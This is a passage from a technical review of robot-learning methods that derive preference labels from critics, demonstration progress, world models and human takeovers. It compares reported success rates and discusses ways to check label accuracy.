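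Luck is a more persistent problem. In pretraining, RECAP subtracts V from the return of the whole episode, so an action gets credit for anything that goes well later, even by chance. In later rounds, RECAP counts only the next 50 steps, or one second, and uses V to estimate the rest of the return. If grasp C is holding the mug loosely after that second, V can predict the average outcome of a loose hold, so whether the mug later slips no longer affects the mark. Luck within the second still does. The shorter window also makes the mark depend on the difference between two estimates, each with its own error.

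Observed returns also depend on who was controlling the robot at the time. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that robot data mix old policies, demonstrations and human corrections, so the resulting values may not describe the current policy. Suppose the robot fumbles a part, a person takes over, and the attempt succeeds. The value function learns that a fumble barely lowers the expected return, though the robot alone might have failed. It can also rate a fumble too low when the newest policy has learned to recover from it.

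The human share of the data can be large. When Yang and colleagues trained a robot to pack phone accessories into a box, people controlled it for 81% of the recorded frames in the first round and 6% in the last. Returns from the first round therefore largely reflect how well people finish the job. The maze experiment with Behavior Preference Regression showed that a critic tied to old behavior can do serious harm.

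### ALOE's action-level critics

ALOE (Action-Level Off-Policy Evaluation) tries to estimate how well the current policy would do. It trains several Q-functions, each of which scores a chunk of 50 actions, with the target

target = discounted rewards during the chunk + γ⁵⁰ × Q(next state, a chunk sampled from the current policy)

The sampled chunk makes the estimate describe the current policy. If the policy has learned to recover from a fumble, that skill can raise the value of the states after one, even if earlier policies always failed there. The long chunks limit bootstrapping. Packing the phone accessories takes about 80 seconds, or 2,400 steps, but an estimate passes through only 48 chunks.

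Bootstrapping from sampled actions carries the risk that RECAP avoids, because a sampled chunk may resemble grasp D. ALOE reduces the effect of overestimated values by scoring actions with the ensemble's lowest estimate during the policy update. It also keeps collecting trials, so the robot can test actions whose values the critics overestimate.

The policy update uses weighted regression on recorded chunks instead of marking them as good or bad. Each chunk's weight depends on how far its score exceeds the average score of chunks sampled from the current policy, and a cap keeps any single chunk from dominating. A preference method could use the same scores to compare two chunks, but Yang and colleagues did not try this.

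They tested four real tasks, with 60 attempts for each final policy. DAgger here means imitating successful data, including human corrections, without a value function.

| Task | DAgger | Weighted regression on observed returns | RECAP | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 43% | 65% | not tested | 80% |
| Folding laundry | 43% | 52% | not tested | 59% |
| Sorting products | 82% | 80% | not tested | 87% |
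| Packing phone accessories | 55% | 80% | 70% | 95% |

ALOE did best on every task. The comparison with weighted regression is the most useful, because the two methods update the policy in nearly the same way but train their critics differently. The 15-point gaps on the two phone tasks are more convincing than the 7-point gaps on the others, since most of the figures have a standard error of about 5 points.

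RECAP's 70% comes from a single task and from Yang and colleagues' own version of the method, which marks only the top 10% of the robot's actions as positive. Weighted regression beat RECAP by 10 points on that task, but the difference could be due to chance. Amin and colleagues found that RECAP did better than weighted regression, though they compared the methods mainly on throughput.

In a further test of ALOE on laundry, hiding the actions from the critic lowered success from 59% to 50%, and replacing the bootstrapped targets with observed returns as well lowered it further to 45%. Both drops were in the expected direction, but neither was clearly larger than the noise. On the phone-packing task, using chunks of 50 instead of single-step targets raised success from 70% to 85% and throughput from 53 to 83 per hour.

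Poor value estimates may be worse than none. When the robot had to sort objects it had never seen, weighted regression on observed returns succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 63% for DAgger and 69% for ALOE. This may be because the value function favored movements that worked only for the familiar objects.

Yang and colleagues also compared the critics' scores with the returns of the current policy. ALOE's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the returns, compared with 0.76 for the value function trained on observed returns. The rank correlations were much closer, at 0.93 and 0.91. Preference labels depend only on the order of the scores, so ALOE's advantage might be smaller for labeling. But both kinds of correlation cover whole attempts, in which later states usually have higher values, so a critic could get high correlations by tracking progress even if it couldn't tell which of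 two grasps was better.

Some evidence suggests that ALOE's critics can distinguish between actions. In similar states, actions from successful attempts scored higher than actions from failed ones, and deliberate, pointless shaking scored lower than a precise insertion. The value function trained on observed returns sometimes gave a high advantage to moments when the gripper had closed on nothing. These checks are useful, but shaking is much easier to recognize as bad than a plausible grasp that fails.

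### Predicting the advantage directly

In *χ0*, Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) keep the good and bad marks but estimate the advantage differently. They object that RECAP subtracts one uncertain estimate from another, so errors in both affect the result. When the result is near the threshold between good and bad, a small error can flip the mark.

Their model takes two frames from the same recording and predicts the progress between them in a single step. This pairwise comparison differs from the others in this report because it compares two moments in one attempt rather than two possible actions.

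χ0 also divides each task into stages that people label by hand. A crumpled shirt may look much the same when the robot has just taken it from the basket and when it has spoiled a fold, so a single progress estimate can be ambiguous. Given the stage, the model only has to judge whether the robot is advancing towards the next subgoal. The top 30% of moments get a positive mark.

For flattening, folding and sorting clothes, the stage-based marks were steadier over time than those from Yu and colleagues' own version of RECAP, and they produced better policies. For hanging a shirt, adding the stages lowered performance, but predicting the advantage directly still worked better than the RECAP version. χ0's gain of nearly 250% in success rate over an earlier model comes from the whole system, which also merges several policies and trains on human corrections.

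Steadier marks are not necessarily more accurate, since a model that reported the same progress every second would be perfectly steady but useless. χ0's training target is the share of the recording that passes between the two frames, which treats progress as constant. If a demonstrator drops a sleeve and picks it up again, the target counts the drop as progress. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The model can correct for it only if drops are rare enough for the model to learn normal progress from the other recordings.

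The marks matter most in recordings that contain mistakes and retries. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds on such recordings and found that RECAP-style marks identified 71 to 86% of the useful moments and χ0-style marks identified 71 to 76%.

### Separating errors from recoveries

An attempt that goes wrong and then recovers contains both actions to avoid and actions to learn. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels the two parts separately. It gives 0 to everything before the recovery, and 1 to the recovery and to successful attempts. These labels follow a fixed rule and need no critic, but the rule depends on knowing where the recovery begins. In simulation, this information comes from the software that caused the error, and on real robots, people set up the errors and demonstrate the recoveries.

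Only attempts that never recover need a learned value function. It measures how closely the attempt resembles successful ones, and the label shrinks over time:

label at step t = learned value × (1 − t/T)³

where T is the length of the attempt. A quarter of the way through, the label is 42% of the learned value, and halfway through it is 13%. The policy can therefore still learn from a good approach that ended in a dropped cup, while the final movements count for almost nothing. The formula assumes that attempts go wrong late. If the robot makes its fatal mistake in the first second, that mistake gets one of the highest labels in the attempt.

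As in RECAP, the policy receives the label as an input, and the robot always runs with the label set to its highest value. Liufu and colleagues compared several ways of using the data on a towel-folding task. In the disturbed condition, a person interfered once during each attempt, for example by moving the towel.

| Training data and labels | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
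| All data, no labels | 20% | 20% |
| All data, weighted by a separate progress model | 50% | 20% |
| All data, RePO-VLA labels | 70% | 70% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the labels. Each figure comes from ten attempts, but across the two conditions there were 4 successes in 20 attempts without labels and 14 in 20 with them, which is fairly strong evidence that the labels help. Liufu and colleagues did not test the fixed rule without the learned value function, so most of the benefit may come from the rule.

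The labels needed enough recovery episodes to be useful. With 50 per task, the labelled policy succeeded in 30% of disturbed attempts on average over four tasks, while a simpler first stage that imitated successes and recoveries without labels averaged 37.5%. With 200 per task, the labelled policy reached 75% on two of the tasks. The first stage had reached 40% on those two, but it was trained with only 50 recovery episodes per task, so the extra data may explain part of the difference.

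Changing the requested value also showed how far the policy relied on the label. The robot folded the towel in 22 of 30 attempts when asked for the highest value and in 14 when asked for the lowest. The label evidently influenced the policy but did not fully separate good behavior from bad.

Liufu and colleagues also compared RePO-VLA with an open-source version of RECAP that omitted RECAP's repeated rounds of new trials. Averaged over pouring water and folding a towel, RECAP succeeded in 75% of undisturbed attempts and RePO-VLA in 70%. With disturbances, RECAP succeeded in 60% and RePO-VLA in 65%. Each average covers 20 attempts, so each difference is a single attempt. The methods also learned from different data, RECAP from the policy's ordinary attempts and RePO-VLA from errors that people had caused on purpose.

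## Labels drawn from progress measures, world models and human corrections

RePO-VLA takes most of its labels from a fixed rule about where a recovery begins. Other methods also base preferences on something more concrete than a bootstrapped critic, such as resemblance to a demonstration, a predicted camera image, a person's decision to take over or the recorded outcome of an attempt. These signals don't inherit overestimates from later states, but each can be wrong for other reasons.

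### Progress through a demonstration

Luu and colleagues start with a policy that succeeds about 40% of the time, let it make 500 attempts at a task and compare the attempts with human demonstrations. Their method, Progress-Guided Preference Generation (PGPG), measures how far an attempt has passed through the frames of a demonstration in the right order. A pretrained vision network converts each camera image into a list of numbers. The similarity between the image at time t and demonstration frame j is then

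P(t, j) = exp(−λ × distance between the two images)

and two further formulas turn similarity into progress, where H is the last frame of the demonstration:

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j)

progress(t) = C(t, H − 1) × P(t, H)

C is the coverage. It is high only if the robot has passed through frames 1 to j in order, and it never falls.

Suppose a demonstration has three frames in which the gripper is first above the mug, then closed around it, and finally holding it in the air. Matching images have a similarity of 1, neighboring frames 0.5, and the first and last frames 0.2. An attempt that passes through all three frames has progress scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. An attempt that raises the gripper without closing it around the mug ends at 0.5, even if its last image perfectly matches the demonstration's last frame.

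The progress score can fall, although Luu and colleagues describe it as never falling. In their formula, only the coverage never falls. If the robot drops the mug and returns to its position above the mug, the second factor lowers the score from 1 to 0.2. This helps labeling, because a segment that includes a drop should lose the comparison.

PGPG scores only actions that the robot has tried, unlike a critic that scores sampled candidates. If the robot tries grasp D, the images show a mug on the table, and the segment gets a low score. If it tries E, the good grasp missing from the data, the images show a lifted mug, and the segment can be labeled as preferred. However, PGPG needs new attempts, so it is not purely offline.

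### From progress to preferences

The obvious way to compare two segments is to add up their progress scores, but this counts old progress again at every step. Suppose one ten-step segment raises progress steadily from 0.1 to 0.5, while in another the robot hovers at 0.9 and achieves nothing. The sums are about 3.2 and 9, so the idle segment wins. PGPG instead uses the gain:

segment score = progress at the end − progress just before the start

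The gains are 0.4 and 0, so the useful segment wins. RECAP's advantage is a similar difference between two estimates.

Comparing segments by gain can also produce wrong labels. A segment that starts with the mug already in the air can make almost no further progress, so it loses to most segments from earlier in the task, however well the robot holds the mug. Luu and colleagues did not account for this when sampling pairs in their main experiments. In a later experiment, they compared only segments that started within 0.05 of the same progress level, which should remove most of this error.

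There may also be several good ways to do a task, so PGPG scores each segment against 10 to 40 demonstrations and keeps the highest score. An attempt can then score well by following one person's approach and another person's grasp. Taking the highest of many scores also favors chance resemblances, much as taking the highest of many Q-values favors overrated actions. On the evidence so far, the benefit outweighs this bias. On Square, a task that involves placing a nut on a rod, using the highest score led to 72% success, compared with 53% for the average score.

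Finally, PGPG drops pairs whose scores are too close and trains on the rest with the segment version of the DPO loss. Raising the required difference made the labels agree more often with the simulator's true reward, but the policy did best at 0.6. At 0.95 the labels were nearly perfect, but too few pairs remained, and success fell sharply.

### Results of the progress labels

The table shows a diffusion policy's success rates on the five Robomimic tasks. Each figure for a trained policy averages 150 attempts across three training runs. Robometer is a large pretrained model that estimates progress from video.

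| Source of the labels | Lift | Can | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 44% | 43% | 39% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Gain in ordered progress (PGPG) | 97% | 89% | 72% | 59% | 56% |
| Sum of ordered progress scores | 32% | 71% | 42% | 47% | 41% |
| Robometer | 39% | 85% | 40% | 28% | 31% |

On Lift, summing the scores produced a worse policy than no preference training at all. But taking the gain does not always help. When Luu and colleagues applied it to dynamic time warping, an older way of aligning two sequences, results got worse on three of the five tasks. The gain seems to help only if the underlying score tracks the steps in order.

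They also trained on labels from the simulator's own reward. PGPG matched these labels on the first three tasks, except on Square with a flow policy, and beat them on Transport and Tool Hang. On those two tasks the reward comes only at the end, so most pairs of segments have almost the same reward and comparing them gives little information. The wins therefore don't show that PGPG's labels are better than the ground truth.

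The demonstrations are used both to score the robot's attempts and as training data, where a demonstrated segment presumably wins most of its comparisons with the robot's own. When Luu and colleagues trained on the robot's attempts alone, while still using demonstrations to score them, success on Lift fell to 33%, below the starting policy. Success on Can and Square still improved, to 65% and 51%. With 40 demonstrations in the training data, success on Lift rose to 95%.

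The main new source of error is the vision network. Success on Square was 72% with the network that Luu and colleagues chose, but only 43%, barely above the starting policy, with SigLIP2, a general image-and-text model. They also warn that hidden objects can cause errors. For example, if the robot closes its gripper beside the mug and the camera cannot see the gap, the attempt may get a nearly full progress score. Tasks that require backtracking are also hard to score, because a necessary step back looks like lost progress.

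PGPG also worked with few demonstrations. Luu and colleagues applied it to GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters, on ten simulated two-part household tasks, using only five demonstrations and 20 attempts per task. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%, compared with 64.8% for imitating the demonstrations and successful attempts. Unlike PGPG, imitation needed the simulator to identify which attempts succeeded.

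Some failures don't show in the averages. On a task that involved putting a book in a caddy, imitation reached 73% and PGPG only 59%. Neither method learned to put two moka pots on a stove, a task on which none of the 20 attempts had succeeded.

### Predicted images and recorded actions

*NORA-1.5* compares actions that the robot has not carried out. For each recorded camera image, the policy proposes several chunks of five actions, and two reward formulas rank them.

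One formula relies on a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show after a given chunk. The reward is higher when the predicted image is closer to a goal image, with both represented as lists of numbers. The goal can be the last image of the recording (the end goal) or the image five steps later (the subgoal). The other formula rewards a chunk for being close to the recorded one:

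action reward = −(total difference between the proposed and recorded chunks)

This term has half the weight of the world model's term in the combined reward. The chunk with the higher reward becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair.

The two rewards fail in different ways. Suppose the recording shows grasp C, which succeeds half the time, and the policy proposes A and another version of C. The action reward is higher for C because C matches the recording, although A is much better. The world-model reward could be higher for A, but only if the model predicts the results of both grasps correctly. Like ADAC's transition model, it may wrongly predict that D lifts the mug. In that case the action reward offers some protection, because D is probably far from the recorded grasp.

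The subgoal reward resembles imitation because its target is the image the demonstrator reached five steps later. Different movements can score well, but they must lead to the same place. Using the end goal as the target leaves more freedom, but the world model must then score a short movement by its resemblance to a distant result.

The table compares these rewards on SimplerEnv, a simulator designed to predict real-robot performance, and on a real robot arm. One simulator test imitates the real scene, and another varies lighting, backgrounds and other details.

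| Reward used for the pairs | Matched scenes | Varied scenes | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 77.9% | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| End goal | 76.4% | 72.5% | not tested |
| Subgoal | 78.7% | 72.2% | not tested |
| Recorded action | 81.2% | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| End goal and recorded action | 82.8% | 71.9% | 61.5% |
| Subgoal and recorded action | 79.0% | 73.0% | 70.0% |

In the matched scenes, the end-goal reward alone made the policy worse. Most of the drop came from a task in which the robot moves one object near another without hitting obstacles, where success fell from 78.7% to 73.9%. *NORA-1.5* suggests that a reward for approaching the goal does not reflect what the robot should avoid on the way. Adding the action reward raised success on this task to 88.0%, presumably because the demonstrators had avoided the obstacles.

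On the real robot, closeness to the recorded action barely helped by itself, and the improvement came from the subgoal. Each robot figure comes from 130 attempts over 13 tasks, so the 13-point gain is probably real, though it is the best of three variants. The best combination in the matched scenes was not the best on the robot, so testing in simulation would not have identified the right reward. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, the starting policy already succeeded 94.5% of the time, and no reward raised this above 95.0%.

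### A takeover as a check on the critic

In PACT, Liu and colleagues keep the critic and use human takeovers to correct it. They assume that the person's first action is better than the action the policy would have taken at that moment. If the critic ranks the two the other way round, the size of its mistake is

violation = max(Q(policy's action) − Q(person's action), 0)

PACT then subtracts part of this violation from the critic's targets for the faulty movements that led to the takeover:

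corrected target = usual target − w × violation

The weight w rises from 0.05 at the start of the faulty stretch to 1 at its end, because later movements are more likely to have caused the takeover. Suppose the policy was about to use grasp D, which the critic scores at 0.95, and the person uses grasp A instead, which it scores at 0.78. The violation is the difference, 0.17. The target for the last faulty movement drops by 0.17, the target for a movement halfway through drops by 0.04, and the target for the first drops by 0.01. If the critic already ranks A above D, the targets stay the same.

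The person takes over before the robot can execute D, so the correction gives D no training target of its own. Its score falls only if the lower scores for the preceding movements carry over to it through the network.

To find the faulty stretch, PACT uses a small progress model that learns from 20 demonstrations to predict how much of the task is complete, with elapsed time as the training target. PACT marks a stretch as faulty when predicted progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The marked movements differed in direction from the nearest demonstration by 64 to 83 degrees, depending on the task, compared with 39 to 55 degrees for the other movements. This confirms that the marked movements were unusual, but not that they caused the takeovers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive movements, or progress that naturally goes up and down, can cause errors in the progress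 model that then reach the critic.

### Why PACT avoids log-probabilities

PACT also gets a preference pair from the takeover for training the policy, but does not apply DPO's loss to it. The policy samples each action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then squashes the result into the robot's allowed range. As the policy becomes more certain, σ shrinks, and even a small difference between two actions produces a huge difference in log-probability.

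Liu and colleagues calculate the effect for a mean halfway between the two actions. If the actions differ by δ before squashing, a log-probability preference loss pushes the mean with a force of

δ / (2σ²)

For δ = 0.2, the force is 0.4 when σ is 0.5 and 40 when σ is 0.05. Training would therefore become less stable as the policy improved. PACT avoids this by working with distances between actions:

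loss = (distance from the person's action)² + 1 / ((distance from the policy's rejected action)² + ε)

Both distances start from the policy's squashed mean action, so σ does not appear. The first term pulls the policy towards the correction. The second pushes it away from the rejected action, but this push fades with distance, whereas plain DPO can keep driving the policy away. The small constant ε limits the push when the policy is very close to the rejected action.

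This solution suits a policy with one typical action per state. A diffusion or flow policy may assign high probability to both A and B, and the average of its actions could lie between two good grasps and miss the mug.

PACT's largest gain in success was on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where it succeeded 62.5% of the time compared with 10% for HIL-SERL. With PACT, people controlled the robot for 32% of the training steps instead of 47%, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes.

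Liu and colleagues also measured how much human help the insertion task needed when they removed each part of the method. People had to control 32.5% of the steps with the full method, 41% without the correction to the critic, and 45% without the policy's preference loss. The preference loss therefore did more to reduce human effort, although the earlier results for this task showed that the critic's correction mattered more for success.

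### Returning the robot to the same state

Wu and colleagues' FlowPRO needs no critic. It collects pairs of movements from the same state by having a person put the objects back after a mistake.

When the operator sees a mistake, they choose how far to rewind the robot, ideally to just before the mistake began. A headset displays the camera image from that moment, so the operator can put the objects back where they were. The operator then demonstrates the right movement. The demonstration becomes the preferred example, and the robot's original movement becomes the rejected one. The robot has carried out both movements, starting from nearly the same state.

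After that starting state, the two movements separate, but FlowPRO's loss needs two actions for the same state. For a state on the rejected path, Wu and colleagues compute a preferred action by finding the nearest point on the person's path and drawing a smooth curve that leads the arm back to it. For a state on the person's path, they have no bad action, so they use the person's action as both preferred and rejected. The comparison then cancels out, and training only imitates the action and keeps the policy near its reference.

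The curves can produce a new kind of wrong label because the robot has never tried them. If the robot has already tipped the mug over, moving the arm back to the person's path will not help, since that path assumes an upright mug. A curve could also pass through an obstacle. Wu and colleagues discuss safeguards for physical plausibility. Their method beat one that compared whole paths by 3 to 7 percentage points, but the two methods also use different loss functions, so the curves may explain only part of that gain.

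The quality of each pair depends on how far the operator rewinds. If the rewind is too short, the preferred movement starts after the mistake and teaches how to recover from it but not how to avoid it. If the rewind is too long, the rejected movement includes good actions. Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned failure detector could eventually trigger the rewind, so that people would only need to provide the correction.

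### Successes, failures and invented failures

A method can also take its preferences from recorded outcomes. In *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026) train a policy by contrasting successful recordings with failed ones and with synthetic behavior outside the data, without estimating a value function. They report substantially better results than existing methods on offline benchmarks with sparse rewards.

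According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, the bad examples are made from successful attempts, either by adding random noise to the actions or by replacing each action with one recorded in a similar state during a failed attempt.

Luck makes some outcome labels wrong, as it did with RECAP's marks. Suppose the recordings contain equal numbers of grasps A, B and C. Of the successful attempts, 40% use A, 35% use B and 25% use C. Of the failures, 20% use A, 30% use B and 50% use C. If each pair matches a random success with a random failure, 31% of the pairs contain the same grasp twice. Among the other pairs, 72% of the labels favor the better grasp. The remaining 28% are wrong, but for any two grasps, correct labels outnumber wrong ones.

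The noisy examples deal with actions that are missing from the data. An invented action can appear only as the rejected one, so D can never be preferred, whatever a critic might have predicted. The same rule prevents E from being preferred, so if noise turns A into E, the better grasp is labeled as worse. Small amounts of noise cause a milder problem. A slightly altered A may work just as well as the original, so the labels train the policy to repeat successful actions precisely, even where precision is unnecessary.

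### Human effort and the limits of demonstrations

The methods differ most in what they ask of people and in whether a good new action can win a comparison.

| Method | Human effort | Ability to exceed the demonstrations | Remaining ways to be fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGPG | Demonstrations, from 5 to about 120 per task | Can reward faster or more reliable work, but not a route that skips demonstrated steps | Hidden objects, misleading image similarity, necessary backtracking |
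| *NORA-1.5* | Demonstrations, 1,000 in total for the real robot | Limited when closeness to recorded actions counts | Wrong predictions, good actions unlike the recorded one |
| PACT | 20 demonstrations per task and control of about a third of the training steps | Can discover better actions through trial and reward | Poor or unnecessary takeovers, faults in the wrong place, critic errors that cause no takeover |
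| FlowPRO | Initial demonstrations, constant supervision, scene resets and corrections | Can go beyond the first demonstrations, but depends on the skill of the corrections | Badly chosen rewinds, constructed actions that would fail |
| Qiu and colleagues | An outcome for each recorded attempt | Can favor the best recorded behavior, but rejects invented actions | Lucky successes, good actions labeled as failures |

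PGPG can reward speed because its segments have a fixed length, so a faster robot makes more progress in each one. It would still penalize a genuine shortcut. In the three-frame example, an attempt that lifted the mug without closing the gripper around it would score only 0.5. PACT doesn't have this limit, because its critic also learns from the reward for completing the task, but it keeps more of the critic's errors.

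Human corrections have another advantage when training continues for several rounds. In PACT and FlowPRO, people respond to the policy's latest mistakes, so a new bad habit can lead to new labels against it. PGPG and *NORA-1.5* use fixed measures. If a policy learned to close its gripper where the camera could not see the gap, PGPG would reward this in every later round. Luu and colleagues label all their pairs before training, so they do not test whether repeated training would exploit the progress measure.

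## How accurate critic-made labels are and how to check them

Most evidence so far about the accuracy of critic-made labels is indirect, because it comes from whether policies got better or worse after training on them. Measuring accuracy directly requires comparing the labels with more trustworthy judgments of the same actions, which few researchers have collected.

### Good and bad marks against human annotation

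Wang and colleagues collected such judgments for the kinds of marks that RECAP and χ0 use. They tested two real-robot tasks, stacking three bowls in order and hanging a key on a hook. For each task they set aside 250 recordings: 100 ordinary demonstrations, 100 with deliberate retries and 50 with deliberate failures. Annotators noted the frame where each retry or failure began. The 20 frames after the start of a retry and the 30 after the start of a failure counted as bad, and all others counted as good.

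Precision is the share of frames the critic marks good that are also labeled good in the annotation. Recall is the share of frames labeled good in the annotation that the critic also marks good.

| Source of the marks | Bowls, precision | Bowls, recall | Key, precision | Key, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP-style | 98.1% | 71.1% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| χ0-style | 97.8% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 75.6% |
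| Direct classifier (ALIGN) | 97.7% | 79.2% | 90.7% | 89.1% |

The precision on bowl stacking is less impressive than it looks, because the bad stretches last a second or less, so few frames are bad. If 3% of frames were bad, marking every frame as good would give a precision of 97%, and a precision of 98.1% would mean that about 45% of the bad frames were still marked good.

The errors come from subtracting value estimates and from applying a threshold. RECAP subtracts two value estimates, here 50 frames apart, so the errors in both affect the result. Suppose normal progress raises the value by 0.05 over 50 frames, the threshold for a good mark is 0.03, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0.028, and about 24% of the frames with normal progress fall below the threshold. χ0 avoids the subtraction but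 still applies a threshold.

The threshold can cause errors even when the value estimates are perfect. Wang and colleagues list the cut-off for RECAP-style marks as the top 70% of scores. If 97% of the frames are good and only 70% can be marked good, recall cannot exceed 72%, and the measured 71.1% is close to that limit. The fixed cut-off may therefore account for most of the good frames missed on this task. For χ0-style marks they list the top 30%, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 70.9%.

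ALIGN trains a classifier to output the mark directly. Each training pair is two frames from the same ordinary demonstration, and it counts as good if the second comes more than 30 frames after the first. In use, the classifier compares frames that are 50 apart, so a bad mark means the robot seems to have made less than 30 frames' worth of normal progress. ALIGN sets no quota for good or bad marks, and recall rose on both tasks.

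The classifier kept more of the good frames than the RECAP-style marks did, but it also let through more bad ones. The figures in the table imply about 35% more on bowl stacking and 13% more on key hanging. Even the advantage in keeping good frames is uncertain on key hanging. The classifier led there by 1.4 points on a combined measure of precision and recall, but the lead shrank to 0.6 or less whenever Wang and colleagues shifted the boundaries of the bad stretches by a few frames.

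### Better labels or better use of them

ALIGN produces new marks and feeds them into every layer of the action network instead of adding them as text. The table reports the two changes separately.

| Marks | How the policy receives them | Bowls, success | Key, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style | Text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| χ0-style | Text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
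| Direct classifier | Text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Direct classifier | Every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Compared with χ0-style marks, the new labels added 13 points on bowl stacking and 7 on key hanging. Changing how the labels were fed in added another 20 and 17 points. Each policy made only 30 attempts per task, so the gain from the labels is four extra successes on bowl stacking and two on key hanging. The 95% interval for the 70.0% figure runs from 52% to 83%. Wang and colleagues caution that these results do not show that each change helps independently.

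An extra experiment gives better evidence for the labels. A different robot opened a wardrobe door, with 50 attempts per method. Both policies received their marks in every layer. The policy with RECAP-style marks succeeded in 64% of attempts, and the one with the classifier's marks succeeded in 86%. Deleting the frames that the classifier marked as bad, 5.7% of the data, raised the success rate of plain imitation from 34% to 76%. This gain must come from the labels, because filtering does not depend on how a policy receives marks.

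None of these results show how often a critic picks the better of two actions in the same state.

### Good segments with negative scores

Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, made a smaller check of a progress-based advantage. Their value function estimates, as a negative number, how many action chunks remain before the goal. The advantage of a chunk is

advantage = V(after the chunk) − V(before the chunk) − 1

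A chunk scores 0 if it makes exactly the expected progress, −0.2 if it makes 80% of that progress, and −1 if it makes none.

For each of four tasks, Qing and colleagues hand-picked ten segments of real-robot attempts that showed progress, ten that showed stagnation and ten that showed regression. The median advantage was highest for progress and lowest for regression on all four tasks. But some progress segments scored near or below zero, because the robot was moving towards the goal more slowly than the value function predicted.

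A threshold at zero would label those segments bad. PF-RL avoids this on real robots by weighting each chunk by exp(advantage/1.5), so the slow chunk gets a weight of 0.88 and the idle one 0.51. A preference label comparing the two would also be correct. However, medians do not show how many individual pairs the scores would put in the wrong order.

### Ranking nearly identical actions

In *VGAS*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder test, choosing between similar actions. They fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on only five demonstrations per task. The resulting policy usually reached for the right object but often missed by a small distance. For each decision, the policy proposed several action chunks, and the simulated robot executed the one with the highest critic score.

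| Method | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Imitation, no critic | 39.8% |
| Ordinary chunk critic | 37.9% |
| Same critic with a conservative Q-learning penalty | 42.2% |
| VGAS | 49.0% |
| VGAS without its distance-based losses | 36.4% |
| VGAS without bootstrapped value targets | 45.5% |

Using the ordinary critic was worse than using no critic. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the critic overrating chunks slightly outside the demonstrations, since picking the highest-scoring candidate tends to select those chunks. The conservative penalty helped a little, but their plots show that it pushed the scores of all the candidates down to a similar low level, where small errors can decide the order.

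VGAS trains the critic to keep near-identical chunks apart. One of its losses asks for

Q(x) − Q(y) = β × (squared distance of y from the demonstrated chunk − squared distance of x)

where β is a scaling constant. The chunk closer to the demonstration should therefore score higher, by an amount that depends on how much closer it is.

The results show that a critic needs this kind of resolution to be useful, but they are weak evidence that it can identify which action earns more reward. VGAS still reached 45.5% without bootstrapped value targets, so closeness to the demonstration accounts for most of the gain. A critic trained this way would rank a slightly altered copy of grasp A above grasp E, which is better but appears in no recording.

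*OVOGO* (2026) reports the same lack of resolution in a critic trained on logged robot experience. Without extra training on rankings, the critic gave nearly the same score to the recorded action and nearby alternatives. *OVOGO* adds synthetic actions, which it uses to teach the critic how to rank actions but not as value targets. This made the score differences clear, but they grew much larger unless the method limited them.

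### Benchmarks with critic-made "human" preferences

Some evidence about critic-made labels comes from research on learning from people. Simulated benchmarks for these methods need thousands of comparisons, which researchers often get from a critic. Hejna and colleagues did this for contrastive preference learning, as did Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*.

Cho and colleagues trained an agent by ordinary online reinforcement learning until it succeeded every time at a simulated manipulation task. They then used its critic to compare 64-step segments from weaker policies, which succeeded 20% or 50% of the time. These conditions favor the critic, because it learned from the true reward and online training could test its mistakes.

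Even so, the weaker policies may do things that are rare in the critic's training data. Hejna and colleagues therefore added the weaker policies' attempts to that data and retrained the critic before labeling. Cho and colleagues skipped this step and warn that their labels may be noisier as a result.

The published scores do not show how much noisier the labels are. On Hejna and colleagues' data, contrastive preference learning succeeded 76% of the time at picking an object from a bin and 25% of the time at pressing a button. On comparable data that Cho and colleagues generated, the success rates were 23% and 64%. But Cho and colleagues also kept the steps after each success, which the earlier dataset had cut off, so the change in labeling is only one possible cause of the differences.

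A method that learns well on such a benchmark has learned to agree with a critic, but may not agree with people. The critic's reward may also be a poor guide to the task. On a door-opening task, Cho and colleagues' method earned the highest return but had a relatively low success rate, which they attribute to an imprecise reward.

### Comparing estimates with returns

The simplest check on a critic is to compare its estimates with the returns that followed. Patil and colleagues did this for OGPO's critics, for example. The check detects general overestimation, which may not affect the labels, but it can miss errors that do.

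Suppose the value of a state varies across a task with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the choice of action adds variation with a standard deviation of only 0.05. A critic that ignored the action and gave the exact value of the state would have a correlation of 0.99 with the true Q-values. Yet it would give every action in a state the same score, so its preference labels would be no better than chance.

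Comparing actions within the same state removes this problem, but recordings rarely allow it.

### Checking pairs by the size of the gap

A more direct check is to try both actions in a pair several times from the same state and let the same policy finish every attempt. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to put the objects back before each new attempt.

Grouping the pairs by the gap between their scores helps show whether the critic's errors are random or systematic. If they are random, accuracy should be close to 50% for tiny gaps and rise as the gap grows, as the flip formula predicts. If accuracy stays low even for large gaps, the critic probably has a systematic error. Soft labels can also be compared with measured accuracy, since about 90% of the pairs with a soft label of 90% should be labeled correctly.

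This check can only find errors on the kinds of pairs it includes. If the test pairs come from recordings, none of them contains grasp D.

### How 95% accuracy can hide a failure

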